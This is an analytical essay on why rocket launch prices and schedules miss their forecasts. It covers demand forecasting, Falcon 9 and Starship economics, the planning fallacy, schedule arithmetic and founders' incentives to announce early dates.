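A price that depends on a high flight rate is in effect a forecast of demand, though builders rarely call it one. Launch companies relearned this after several firms planned, in the 1990s, to provide telephone or internet service through fleets of low-orbit satellites. Ansar and Flyvbjerg put Motorola's spending on one of them, Iridium, at $6 billion. Iridium opened its service in November 1998 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1999. Two similar companies, ORBCOMM and Globalstar, filed for bankruptcy in 2000 and 2002. Teledesic, which had planned 840 satellites and later 288, launched one test satellite and stopped work in 2002.

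Most of these companies bought launches for their first satellites, but the larger second round of launches, for replacements, rival fleets and Teledesic's hundreds of satellites, never came. Boeing had designed its Delta IV rocket partly for commercial customers. In 2003, less than a year after the first flight, the company took a charge of about $1.1 billion on its launch and satellite business and withdrew the rocket from the commercial market. Kistler Aerospace, a start-up that had designed a reusable rocket for the new fleets, went bankrupt the same year without launching anything.

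Each year, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and a committee of industry advisers forecast commercial launches. In the late 1990s these forecasts included hundreds of satellites that were never launched. In 2002 the committee began to correct its near-term forecasts for large communications satellites with a *realization factor*, the share of forecast satellites that had flown. It compared forecasts with launches over the previous five years, then multiplied the new forecast by the highest and lowest shares to get a range. If the shares had ranged from 60% to 90%, a forecast of 20 satellites for the coming year would become 12 to 18.

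This is a sensible way to apply the outside view to demand. A satellite on the list may be late from its factory, wait for a grounded rocket or lose its funding, and the factor accounts for all of these without anyone having to predict which will happen. But the factor can only shrink the list, so it could not correct the forecasters' next error, which was to miss customers nobody had thought of.

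In 2013 the FAA and its advisers forecast an average of about 31 commercial launches a year worldwide through 2022. The actual number was a little over 20 a year for the first four years, but by the end the forecast was far too low. SpaceX alone launched 61 times in 2022, and 34 of those launches carried its own Starlink satellites, a project it did not announce until 2015. Its other 27 launches were not far from what a forecaster in 2013 might have guessed.

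The Shuttle's planners counted on demand for satellite launches that never materialized, while the forecasters of 2013 failed to predict the largest satellite fleet in history. Always cutting demand estimates would have been right for Teledesic but badly wrong for the 2020s. Asking who will pay for the flights is more useful. A forecast should count only a small share of the flights on customers' wish lists and a larger share of those under signed contracts. A launch company that is building its own satellites needs separate treatment, because its flight rate depends on whether the satellite business can pay for the flights.

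### Falcon 9: more flights than anyone forecast, at a higher price

Whether SpaceX kept its price promise for Falcon 9 depends on how much the customer launches. In 2005 the company offered to carry about 9,500 kg to low Earth orbit, with a wide nose cone, for $35 million, or about $58 million in 2025 dollars. In 2025 the published price was about $70 million, and by then the rocket could carry about 17,500 kg and still land its booster. After inflation, a customer with one medium-sized satellite therefore pays about a fifth more than SpaceX first announced. A customer who can fill the rocket pays about $4,000 per kilogram instead of $6,100, about a third less.

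Its record on reuse is similarly mixed:

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Reuse the whole rocket (2011) | SpaceX reuses the booster but gave up on recovering the second stage |
| Fly a booster ten times without refurbishment between flights (2018) | A booster made its tenth flight in 2021, with inspection and some work between flights |
| Fly a booster 100 times with maintenance (2018) | 34 reuses of one booster |
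| Launch the same booster twice within 24 hours in 2019 | Not achieved; the shortest gap has been about nine days |

The figure of 34 reuses comes from the documents SpaceX filed for its 2026 share sale, as summarised in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX stock*. According to the same documents, 157 of the 165 Falcon launches in 2025 used boosters that had flown before. SpaceX missed its most ambitious targets, but it was the first company to make reuse of an orbital rocket routine.

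SpaceX has come much closer to meeting its yearly flight targets for Falcon than its dates for new rockets. Musk aimed for 60 launches in 2022, and the company made 61. It aimed for 100 in 2023 and made 96, and for almost 150 in 2024 and made 134. The largest shortfall was around 10%. These targets covered only the next 12 months, for a rocket already flying every week, so they are no guide to promises about a rocket that has not reached regular service.

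SpaceX reached these rates largely by being its own customer. Starlink accounted for 122 of its 165 launches in 2025, leaving 43 for everyone else. If SpaceX had flown only those 43, each would have had to cover nearly four times as much of the fixed costs. The Shuttle's planners needed other people to invent new uses for space, but SpaceX built the satellites itself and had the money to keep launching them. Starlink also had paying subscribers, and it earned $11.4 billion in revenue in 2025.

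SpaceX's rockets also fly fairly full. The filing reports 2,213 tonnes launched in 2025, or about 13.4 tonnes per flight. That is roughly three-quarters of what a Falcon 9 can carry when its booster is recovered, compared with the 12% in NASA's Shuttle plan.

SpaceX's cost per flight is less certain. In 2020 Musk put the cost of one more launch with a reused booster at about $15 million, and another SpaceX manager gave a total of $28 million. The published price then was about $60 million. If the two cost figures are defined consistently, fixed costs came to about $13 million a flight in a year with around 25 launches. Fixed costs per flight should have fallen since, although total fixed costs have surely grown. Neither figure comes from audited accounts, so a forecaster should treat them as rough evidence that the price is about twice the cost.

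Price claims for SpaceX's larger rocket repeat NASA's old mistake. The Miami Herald article gives Falcon Heavy a cost of $1,400 per kilogram, 92% below a historical average of $18,500. That figure comes from dividing $90 million by the rocket's maximum payload of 63,800 kg. But Falcon Heavy can lift that much only if SpaceX discards all three boosters. The $90 million price was for launches in which SpaceX recovered them, and in 2018 Musk put the price of a fully expendable launch at $150 million. At that price, a full load would cost about $2,350 per kilogram, but no customer has yet had a payload near that size.

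### Starship's payload and price

SpaceX has promised for years that Starship will carry more than 100 tonnes to low Earth orbit and return intact. In April 2024 Musk said that the version then flying could carry about 40 to 50 tonnes. The current version is larger, and each of its two orbital flights in 2026 released 26 of the new Starlink V3 satellites. If each satellite weighs about two tonnes, the figure usually given, each load was about 50 tonnes. SpaceX may have chosen to fly these tests half full, so the loads don't show that the rocket falls short, but no flight has yet carried 100 tonnes.

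The payload also determines how many flights a job takes. NASA has hired SpaceX to land astronauts on the Moon with a version of Starship that other Starships must first refuel in orbit. The Space Review's *Back in the win column* (2025) reported that some people argue this will take 15 to 20 tanker flights, and that neither NASA nor SpaceX had given an updated estimate. If each tanker carried half as much propellant, the number of tanker flights would double, and so would the cost of refueling.

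Starship's price target of $10 to $100 per kilogram equals $1 million to $10 million for a flight carrying 100 tonnes. SpaceX spent about $3 billion on developing Starship in 2025, which can serve as a rough assumption for the yearly fixed cost of running it. That may be too high once development slows, or too low once SpaceX has to pay for several pads and a large factory.

| Starship flights a year | Fixed cost per flight | Per kg at 100 tonnes | Per kg at 50 tonnes |
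|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $120 million | $1,200 | $2,400 |
| 100 | $30 million | $300 | $600 |
| 365 | $8.2 million | $82 | $164 |

These figures leave out propellant, repairs and the cost of building the ships, which would add roughly $2 million a flight if each ship flew 100 times. SpaceX would therefore need about one fully loaded flight a day to reach even the top of its price range. To reach $10 per kilogram, it would need daily flights and fixed costs well below $1 billion a year. At 25 flights a year, Starship would still be cheaper per kilogram than Falcon 9 for anyone who could fill it, so it could be a very good rocket even if it missed its target by a factor of ten.

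Starship's promised price depends on the flight rate Musk forecast in August 2026, at least one flight a day within about a year. Starship had made four flights in 2026 by mid-November, and 46 days passed between the last two. Falcon launches grew from about 25 in 2020 to 165 in 2025, and never much more than doubled in a single year.

Daily flights would also need enough cargo to fill them. At 100 tonnes each, they would lift 36,500 tonnes a year. SpaceX launched 2,213 tonnes in 2025 and says this was more than 80% of the world's total, so daily Starship flights would lift at least 13 times as much as all the world's rockets did that year. If every flight carried 26 satellites, SpaceX would have to build about 9,500 large satellites a year. Tanker flights could use some of the capacity, since propellant costs little, but ten Moon landings a year at 20 tankers each would take only 200 flights.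 The forecast is very unlikely to come true within a year, because a new rocket, a new satellite industry and a refuelling system would all have to arrive at almost the same time.

SpaceX has yet to recover both Starship stages from the same launch, and the price target assumes it will do so on almost every one. On Flight 15, the launch tower caught the ship after about 22 hours in space, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). SpaceX had caught boosters on earlier flights and planned to catch the Flight 15 booster too, but diverted it to a splashdown in the Gulf of Mexico. Boyle reported that the Flight 14 booster also came down in the Gulf, and that one of its 33 engines had shut down early on the way up.

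SpaceX kept one Starship promise from 2026. Its share-sale filing aimed for a first commercial payload in the second half of the year, and Flight 14 put working Starlink satellites into orbit on September 28. A strict scorer might object that the satellites were SpaceX's own, so it would have been wise to decide before the launch whether those counted as a commercial payload.

### How launch can get cheaper while prices stay high

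A Cambridge study estimated current launch costs at $3,868 per kilogram and forecast $1,569 in 2030 and $273 by 2040. Its lead author, Alessio Terzi, said launch costs were falling faster than shipping costs did when steam replaced sail. "I don't think Cambridge professors have been buying many rockets recently," an executive told The Space Review.

The three figures lie close to a single curve. From 2030 to 2040 the cost falls by about 16% a year, which halves it every four years. The same rate would take it from $3,868 to $1,569 in just over five years, so the projection in effect assumes that costs keep falling by a constant percentage for 15 years. The costs of many technologies have fallen this way for long periods, usually while production was growing quickly. Launch costs have fallen less smoothly, in steps as new rockets entered service, and the Shuttle was supposed to be one of those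 steps.

Falcon 9 can't reach the curve's 2040 figure of $273 per kilogram at any flight rate. A flight carrying 17.5 tonnes would have to cost $4.8 million, but Musk has valued the second stage it throws away at about $10 million. Starship could reach that price by carrying 100 tonnes for about $27 million a flight. According to the table above, that would take somewhat more than 100 full flights a year, well short of one a day. The Cambridge figure for 2040 is therefore much easier to believe than SpaceX's own target, though it depends on one or two rockets that are not yet in regular service.

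The executive was talking instead about the price and availability of a launch today. New Glenn and Vulcan were grounded, and India's PSLV, which is popular for small satellites, had failed twice in a row. Companies that had used SpaceX's shared launches, which carry many small satellites at once, found none on offer after 2028. Some brokers responded by buying whole Falcon 9 launches and reselling the space. One of them, SEOPS, had sold more than 90% of its first such mission in under three months, two years before launch. Peter Beck of Rocket Lab said he had never seen launch so constrained, and Firefly had sold most of its 2027 launches. Both companies sell rockets and benefit when customers believe launches are scarce, so the brokers' decision to spend their own money is stronger evidence of a shortage.

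A launch company's costs can fall while its prices stay the same, because its prices depend on what customers would have to pay elsewhere. Suppose company A can launch a satellite for $30 million and company B for $90 million, and customers have more satellites than A can carry. Some of them must use B, and they will pay at least $90 million. A has no reason to charge its own customers much less, so it keeps most of the difference. If A then cuts its cost to $15 million without adding launches, its profit rises and its price stays the same. Prices fall only when A can carry nearly everyone, or when a rival with similar costs has spare capacity.

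Falcon 9's published price fits this account. It rose from $62 million in 2018 to about $70 million in 2025, a fall of about an eighth after inflation, while the number of Falcon launches a year rose eightfold. SpaceX could also use each launch it sells to carry its own Starlink satellites, so it will not sell a launch for less than it is worth to Starlink. The price can therefore stay high even if the rocket flies often and costs less to launch than any other.

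Launch supply may tighten further before it loosens. SpaceX expects Falcon 9 launches to decline as Starship takes over, according to its filing, although it plans to keep the older rocket for jobs such as carrying NASA's crews. If Starship is late and Falcon 9 winds down on schedule, customers will face a gap in supply. If New Glenn, Vulcan, Neutron and Starship all enter regular service within a few years of one another, there could be more rockets than cargo, as there were after the satellite companies of the 1990s collapsed. A satellite owner budgeting for a 2028 launch should therefore rely on a written quote, and use a cost curve such as Cambridge's only for satellites that will fly much later.

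## Why sincere schedules run late

A rocket builder can believe every date in its schedule and still launch years late. Some companies announce dates they doubt, but people who forecast in good faith also tend to name dates that are too early. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) point out in *Time Predictions* that people need not be optimistic to make overoptimistic forecasts. The causes of delay include psychology, hardware problems, and the arithmetic of schedules.

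### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky traced the planning fallacy to the inside view in *Intuitive Prediction* (a 1977 report, published as a paper in 1979). Their example is a building that will open on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large, and a planner who works through the steps one by one tends to miss this. Planners who add a safety margin usually add too little because they stay close to the original date. Kahneman and Tversky noted that people often make the error even when penalised for it. But they argued mostly from examples and acknowledged that nobody had systematically tested their remedies.

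Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea by asking university students when they would finish a piece of work, then finding out when they did.

| Task | Predicted (days) | Actual (days) | Ratio | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.6 | 30% |
| School work due to be done within a week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 37% |
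| Other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 43% |
| School project, predicted while thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 44% |

The averages leave out work that was still unfinished when the researchers stopped checking, including four of the 37 theses, so the true delays were longer. Fewer than half of the thesis students finished by the date they had predicted if "everything went as poorly as it possibly could".

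The students seem to have believed their predictions. In the experiment on week-long tasks, students who were told that the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic as the others. On average the students were 70% to 74% sure of finishing on time, and about 40% did. When students thought aloud, 71% of their thoughts were about their plans, 7% about past experience and 3% about what might go wrong. They also tended to blame temporary causes more for their own past lateness than for a friend's.

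In a fourth experiment, Buehler and colleagues tried to correct the error. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away, and the computer recorded when each student finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar work. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual and described how that might happen.

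| Group | Predicted (days) | Actual (days) | Finished by the predicted time | Average size of error (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompting | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Recalled past work and applied it | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Recalling the past made little difference until the students had to connect it with the task in front of them. Even then their predictions were no more accurate, because they were too late about as often as too early. Correcting a launch date from the record should likewise remove the bias but leave the uncertainty.

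Newer tests support the finding but suggest that the effect can be small. Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, found in two studies that people who believed they usually finished late did not predict later dates for their next project. In four more studies, with 1,425 participants, some people listed similar past projects and how late each had been before predicting when they would finish the next one. This reduced the bias in three of the four. In the last study, on projects due in about two weeks, people who followed the procedure finished about 0.4 days before their predicted date, and the others finished about 0.4 days after theirs. Friesdorf left out projects whose deadlines had changed, 84 of the 372 in the follow-up, which may have removed some of the latest projects.

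Outsiders can make the same mistake. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 markets on Manifold in which people asked whether they would reach a personal goal. The final prices implied that 49.4% would succeed, but 45.0% did. Markets on outside events were off by about one point. The overestimate appeared as people traded, even in markets where the person with the goal never placed a bet. By contrast, observers in a fifth experiment by Buehler and colleagues predicted later finishes than the students achieved, and made more use of the students' past record. The results may differ because Manifold's traders often knew little beyond the goal itself. A launch forecaster who has read only the company's plan is in a similar position.

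These results show that honest people predict they will finish sooner than they do, but not how far off a rocket company's dates will be. A student works alone on a familiar kind of task, while a new rocket needs hundreds of people and parts that nobody has made before. The ratios of 1.6 and 1.8 for some student tasks are close to the median of 1.9 for the twelve rockets, but that is probably a coincidence.

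*The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room* (Katt, Tawfik and colleagues, 2021) compared nine surgeons' time estimates with the actual times of 759 operations. The surgeons judged their own operating time without bias but underestimated the total time in the room by 17.3%. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants also came close when predicting a short task they controlled, expecting to take 99 seconds working alone and taking 93.7. A rocket company may similarly be right about how long its engineers need to design a tank, and wrong about when the tank will be ready to fly.

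Teams and leaders may be especially prone to underestimating schedules. Jarrett's *Is your time always running out?* (2005) describes two studies by Buehler and others in which groups of business students were more optimistic than individuals. Flyvbjerg's *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) cites an experiment in which people made to feel powerful were more likely to underestimate how long a task would take. These findings suggest that a founder surrounded by a committed team is poorly placed to notice that a schedule is too optimistic.

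A forecaster can look for the planning fallacy in how a company explains its earlier delays. If its executives blame each delay on a one-off event, such as a bad valve or a storm, and plan as though nothing similar will happen again, they are reasoning as the students did. It can help to ask by what percentage the company will overrun its schedule, instead of how long the rocket will take. Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking about cost estimates in this way, because it brings past overruns to mind.

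### Waiting for the slowest part

Suppose a rocket has ten subsystems, such as engines, tanks, flight software and the launch pad, and each has an 80% chance of being ready by the launch date. If their delays are independent, the chance that all ten are ready is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Ten managers could each say truthfully that they would probably be on time, and the launch would still be late about nine times out of ten. To have an 80% chance of launching on time, the company would need each subsystem to have about a 98% chance of being ready.

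A rocket can't fly until its last subsystem is ready, so time saved on one subsystem doesn't make up for a delay in another. This makes the average launch later than a plan built from average times. Suppose a rocket has two subsystems, each equally likely to take two years or four, independently of the other. Each takes three years on average, so a planner might promise a launch in three years. But the rocket flies after two years only if both subsystems are quick, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it flies after four, so the average wait is 3.5 years. With ten such subsystems, the average is almost exactly four years.

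These calculations change if the delays are linked. In each row of the next table, every subsystem on its own still has an 80% chance of being ready.

| How the delays are linked | Chance that all ten are ready |
|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 11% |
| A 10% chance of a shared problem, such as a cash shortage, that delays all ten; otherwise independent | 28% |
| All ten are on time or all ten are late | 80% |

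The middle figure is the 90% chance of avoiding the shared problem multiplied by the chance that all ten subsystems are then ready, at 8/9 each. Links like these make an on-time launch more likely than the simple calculation suggests, so 11% is too pessimistic for a company whose main risk is running out of money. Other links make delays worse. If an engine turns out heavier than planned, the engineers may have to redesign the tank as well, and the second delay starts only when the first ends.

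Steps that follow one another cause a different problem, because planners often add up the most likely time for each. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen explain in *When 2 + 2 should be 5* that only average times can safely be added this way. Suppose each of ten steps has a 75% chance of taking one month and a 25% chance of taking five. Adding the most likely times gives a plan of ten months. But each step takes two months on average, so the job takes 20 months on average, and the chance of finishing in ten is under 6%.

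Spare time in a schedule can absorb some delays. Vazquez (2023), in *Emerge of scaling in project schedules*, gives an example in which one job takes ten days while two others, done one after the other, take two and four. The two shorter jobs can slip by a total of four days without delaying the project. For real construction schedules, however, he found that removing all the spare time from his model hardly changed the predicted delay, because the delays were much longer than the spare time.

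A forecaster should therefore count the major items that have to finish in the last few months before launch and check how much spare time each one has. A builder that names a single remaining obstacle may be right, but it may be naming only the slowest one at the moment. Delays in other parts can go unnoticed until that one is fixed.

### New engines, ground tests and licences

Most of a new rocket's parts have to pass tests before they fly, and nobody knows in advance how many attempts that will take. Engines are usually the hardest. Their pumps and combustion chambers work under extreme pressure and heat, and a fault may appear only after a long firing. Engineers then have to find the cause, change the design, build another engine and test again.

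A schedule normally assumes that an engine will pass its test on the first attempt. Suppose each attempt takes six months and has an even chance of success. The schedule allows six months, but the average time is twelve, and a quarter of engines will need at least three attempts. A forecaster can find this problem by asking how many test failures the schedule allows for, since a date that allows for none is a best case.

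Late engines held up the Vulcan rocket. In September 2014, United Launch Alliance and Blue Origin agreed to develop the BE-4 engine for it, planning full-scale engine tests in 2016 and a first flight in 2019. Blue Origin first fired a complete engine in October 2017, and the first flight engines did not reach United Launch Alliance until autumn 2022. Outsiders can't tell whether the rest of the rocket would have been ready in 2019, because United Launch Alliance didn't have to finish it while waiting for the engines.

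Once the engines for United Launch Alliance's Vulcan rocket arrived, the upper stage became the slowest part. Builders run qualification tests, which push a sample part beyond what it will meet in flight and often destroy it. In March 2023, when the company was aiming for a May launch, a test version of the upper stage leaked hydrogen and exploded on its stand. The company sent the stage meant for flight back to the factory to strengthen the tank, and Vulcan flew in January 2024.

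Licences and launch sites can hold up a rocket that already works. Rocket Lab opened a launch pad in Virginia in December 2019 and planned to fly Electron from it in 2020. Electron was by then reaching orbit regularly from New Zealand, but NASA, which runs the Virginia range, still had to certify the software for a new safety unit that destroys a rocket if it strays off course. Electron first flew from Virginia in January 2023, more than two years late.

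Other regulatory delays may hold up a launch much less than they seem to. The FAA planned to finish its environmental review of Starship launches from Texas by the end of 2021 and finished in June 2022. Starship first flew with its booster ten months later, so the review was probably not the only thing holding it back. A late licence delays the launch only if the rocket is otherwise ready. A forecaster should ask which approvals are outstanding, who grants them, and whether that agency has approved anything similar before, because a rocket with a long flight record can still have a new safety unit, as Electron did.

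### A few very long delays

A task can't finish much sooner than the work allows, but it can finish almost any amount later. A few extreme delays can therefore pull the average well above the typical delay, as they did for the NASA missions that Ansar and Flyvbjerg studied.

Other kinds of work show the same skew. In *How do people plan digitally*, Halder, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) followed 24,265 tasks in a planning app. Half of the completed tasks were done within half a day of being entered, but the average was 1.44 days. The curve Vazquez uses for delays to individual construction jobs implies an average delay about twice the median.

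Vazquez's forecasts for whole projects are much less believable. For one project, his model gives a 95% chance of finishing more than 42 years late, which shows how sensitive such a model is to its assumptions about extreme delays. Among the twelve rockets, the longest slip was only about one and a half times the median, although the table leaves out rockets that never flew.

Accidents cause many of the longest launch delays. *Flexibility Management for Space Logistics via Decision Rules* (Chen, Gardner and colleagues, 2021) lists the delays after two failed cargo launches to the International Space Station. Antares, a rocket then built by Orbital Sciences, did not fly again for 720 days after its failure in October 2014. Falcon 9 took 285 days to launch cargo to the station again after its 2015 failure, though it launched satellites sooner.

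In their planning model, Chen and colleagues ignored delays of more than 90 days, reasoning that mission planners would start again with a new plan. That makes sense for a planner who can change the mission, but it would mislead a satellite owner who has to wait. If 19 launches are each 10 days late and one is 720 days late, the median delay is 10 days but the average is about 46. An average from a few good years may not include any accidents, so it is worth checking whether a company's published delay figures leave out periods when the rocket was grounded.

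### Choosing the earliest date

Even if every builder's estimate were unbiased, a customer who picked the earliest date would usually get the rocket later than estimated. Smith and Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. A date can be early because the builder is fast or because the estimate happens to be too early, and choosing the earliest date favours both.

Suppose three builders would each take 48 months to deliver a rocket. None of them knows this, and each bids 36, 48 or 60 months with equal probability. Each builder's bids average 48 months, so none is biased. There are 27 equally likely combinations of bids. The earliest bid is 36 months in 19 of them, 48 months in seven and 60 months in one. The average winning bid is therefore

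(19 × 36 + 7 × 48 + 1 × 60) / 27 = 40 months.

On average, the customer who takes the earliest date waits eight months longer than promised, even though nobody was dishonest or optimistic. With ten bidders, the average winning bid falls to about 36 months and the expected delay rises to almost a year.

If some builders are faster, the earliest bid is more likely to come from one of them, so choosing it can still be sensible. However, believing its date is a mistake. Kahneman and Tversky had already given the basic remedy of moving an extreme estimate towards the average for its class, and moving it further when such estimates have predicted poorly. In the example, the bids contain no information about who is faster, so the right forecast for every builder is 48 months. A customer who knew that early bidders usually delivered sooner would move the winning bid only part of the way to the average.

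The same selection happens within a company when managers choose the design with the shortest schedule, and among investors when they back the start-up with the earliest launch date. The bias is in whatever measure people use to choose. A satellite owner who picks the cheapest launch should expect the quoted price to be too low, while the date may be no more biased than other bidders' dates. The effect is strongest when there are many bidders, their estimates are rough, and one bid is far ahead of the rest.

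These mechanisms answer part of an objection that Flyvbjerg (2005) makes in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*. He argues that if honest technical mistakes made projects late and costly, the errors should average out near zero and shrink as forecasters learn. In his data on transport projects they mostly do neither, so he concludes that the causes must be psychological or political. This is a good argument against blaming random mistakes in a single estimate, but waiting for the slowest part and choosing the best bid both produce one-sided errors even when the estimates are unbiased. Better data on each part would reduce these errors but might not remove them. A missed launch date is therefore weak evidence that the builder was insincere, and an internal schedule later than the public one would be much stronger evidence.

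## Why founders promise early, and how hype cycles reward it

A founder who announces an early launch date gets most of the benefit at once and faces any consequences of the delay years later, so even a founder who knows the likely date has a reason to give an earlier one. Doing this knowingly, to win approval or money, is called strategic misrepresentation. Founders also miss dates they believed, so a delay alone doesn't show that a founder was insincere.

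### What an early date buys

Investors can reward optimism before anyone can check it. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) gives the example of Eurotunnel, the company behind the railway tunnel under the English Channel. When Eurotunnel sold shares in 1987, it told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The share price more than tripled over the next year and a half, then fell by two-thirds once cost overruns appeared. By then the company had raised its money and started digging. The finished tunnel cost twice the forecast.

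Rocket builders raise money in a similar way. Rocket Lab announced Neutron while it was arranging the SPAC merger that took it public. SpaceX set out its plans for Starship in 2026 while seeking about $75 billion from new shareholders, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Musk also gains from high expectations, because some of his share awards depend on SpaceX meeting market value targets, according to LPL Financial's *Counting Down to the SpaceX Launch* (2026). But promises alone can't earn him those awards, which also require a Mars colony of at least a million people.

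An early date also helps a company win contracts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that construction firms bid low when they expect to recover the difference through later contract changes. Similarly, a launch company can promise an early date and deliver later if its customers tolerate delay.

An early date can also keep customers from going to rivals. Computer game publishers keep missing their announced release dates, even though they release many titles and should be good at forecasting. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe these dates as "cheap talk" meant to stop customers from buying a competitor's game. A satellite owner might similarly put off booking an existing rocket if a cheaper one is due in two years, but would be unlikely to wait six. Engineers choosing an employer face much the same decision.

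Finally, a tight date can push staff to work faster. Ansar and Flyvbjerg recount that Musk once estimated a six-month delay to a Tesla battery factory would cost more than $1 billion a month in lost revenue. By that estimate, a deadline that saved even one month would justify considerable embarrassment if the company missed it.

The rewards for promising early can outweigh the cost of being late. Suppose a founder privately expects a rocket to take about four years. A launch contract would be worth $100 million to the company, and delivering late would cost it $20 million in penalties and lost goodwill.

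| | Founder promises two years | Founder promises four years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning the contract | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of being late | 90% | 40% |
| Expected gain | 0.5 × (100 − 0.9 × 20) = $41 million | 0.2 × (100 − 0.4 × 20) = $18.4 million |

Promising the early date is worth more than twice as much as promising the realistic one, even though the company will miss the early date nine times in ten. The realistic date would pay better only if being late cost the company more than about $81 million.

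Honest builders also feel pressure to promise early dates. If customers have learned to double every announced timeline, they will expect eight years from a builder who honestly estimates four. The builder may then say two years and expect customers to interpret that as four. This does little harm among people who know the convention, but it misleads a first-time investor who takes the date literally.

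### Telling delusion from deception

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors divide the causes of bad forecasts into delusion, deception and bad luck. Delusion is honest error, mainly the planning fallacy, and deception is strategic misrepresentation. They think delusion is more likely where people rarely repeat similar projects or learn the results too late to improve. Deception is more likely where forecasters gain from a favourable number, know more than the people paying, and will escape blame if the project disappoints.

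| | Little to gain from optimism | Much to gain from optimism |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, clear feedback | Weather forecasters: little bias | Game publishers: release dates they often miss |
| Rare or slow feedback | Owners of small firms: honest overconfidence | New kinds of chemical plant: costs over twice the first estimate |

A company announcing its first rocket belongs in the bottom right corner because it has little experience to learn from, needs money, and knows far more about the engineering than its investors do.

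The best evidence of deliberate bias comes from transport. In a study of 234 road and rail projects, people gave "deliberately slanted forecasts" as a main cause of inaccurate traffic figures for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors attribute the gap partly to funding. Cities compete for limited grants to build railways, while road money usually comes in blocks that individual projects don't have to compete for. But roads are also more common, so planners get more practice at forecasting them.

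Musk missed his yearly targets for Falcon launches by about 10% at most, while SpaceX's new rockets took two to seven times as long as promised. He had reasons to impress investors in both cases, but Falcon's weekly flights gave him far better information, which suggests that much of the error on new rockets is honest. This is not conclusive, because exaggerating is also riskier when people can check the promise within a year.

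Ansar and Flyvbjerg instead read SpaceX's lateness as "a strategic bias more than a cognitive one", and argue that Musk uses optimistic forecasts to motivate his team and attract customers and investors. In support, they note that he has made such forecasts since Zip2, his first company, including about rockets, car sales and factory openings.

This evidence shows that Musk habitually promised early and had a motive to, but not that he disbelieved his dates. Someone who sincerely underestimated every job would have the same record. The same paper found no significant difference between the schedule overruns of SpaceX and NASA, and NASA has no shareholders to impress, though it competes for money from Congress. Early dates also help sincere optimists win funding, so investors may back people who believe their own schedules.

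A second, private forecast would be much better evidence. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors describe something close to this at the Sydney Opera House, which cost 102 million Australian dollars against a published budget of 7 million. The architect's son said that politicians had published a budget only an eighth of the real one to get the building approved. If he was right, the real budget was about 56 million, and misrepresentation would account for a factor of eight in the overrun and ordinary error for a factor of about two.

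Outsiders rarely see a rocket builder's internal schedule, but they can look at how it spends its money. A company that really expects to launch next year will be training its launch crew, finishing its pad and ordering parts for the second rocket.

### What SpaceX told different audiences

Another test is to compare a company's statements in different settings. A careless remark at a conference carries little risk, while a false statement in a share prospectus can lead to legal trouble. If the dates become later or vaguer where errors are riskier, somebody at the company doubts the dates announced elsewhere.

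| Subject | Musk in public, 2026 | SpaceX in its share-sale filing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in orbit | "A no-brainer"; the cheapest place for AI within two to three years (January) | First satellites "as early as 2028"; may never be commercially viable |
| Starship's flight rate | Probably at least one flight a day within a year (August) | No assurance of reaching the target rate on time, or at all |

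Musk's claim about data centres is hard to reconcile with the filing. Counting from January 2026, his claim requires orbit to be the cheapest place for AI by January 2029, a year after SpaceX's earliest date for starting to deploy the satellites. In its *S-1/A* (2026), an amended prospectus, SpaceX also says that computing satellites need a fully reusable Starship to be "economically compelling" at scale, and warns that its rocket programmes have "historically required substantial time and resources" to reach a commercially useful flight rate.

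Much of this caution is a legal formality. US law requires a prospectus to list risks, and the list helps protect the company from lawsuits, as Reuters explained. SpaceX's list ran to 38 pages, according to Moneywise's *SpaceX's IPO filing has a whopping 38 pages of risk factors*. A warning that Starship may be late would appear whether or not managers thought it likely. The prospectus was also promotional, and Fortune (2026) described SpaceX as presenting itself as a competitor in every major technology market of the next century. The dated forecasts are therefore more useful than the warnings.

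SpaceX met one of those forecasts in September 2026, when Starship delivered its first payload to orbit. According to the company's account, reprinted by David (2026) in *SpaceX Report*, SpaceX made contact with all 26 satellites soon after their release. The satellites still had to raise their orbits and pass checks before serving customers, but SpaceX had promised only delivery in the filing.

This was a fairly easy forecast. SpaceX published the prospectus in May, when Starship had flown 11 times, and gave itself until the end of December. In a network update from about mid-2025, reported by ISPreview, the company had aimed to start launching these satellites in the first half of 2026. The first delivery missed that earlier target by about three months.

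A single success is also weak evidence. SpaceX was certain to meet this date if its filed dates were always right, and had about a one in three chance if they were only as reliable as the checkable goals in the New York Times count, of which Musk met 35%. Meeting it therefore favours the view that filed dates are always right by about three to one, and by less after allowing for the short deadline.

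New Space Economy looked at target dates for eight pieces of SpaceX hardware that had flown, and labelled each date as Musk's prediction or official guidance from SpaceX or NASA. The median slip ratio was almost the same for both, at 2.74 for Musk's dates and 2.80 for the official ones.

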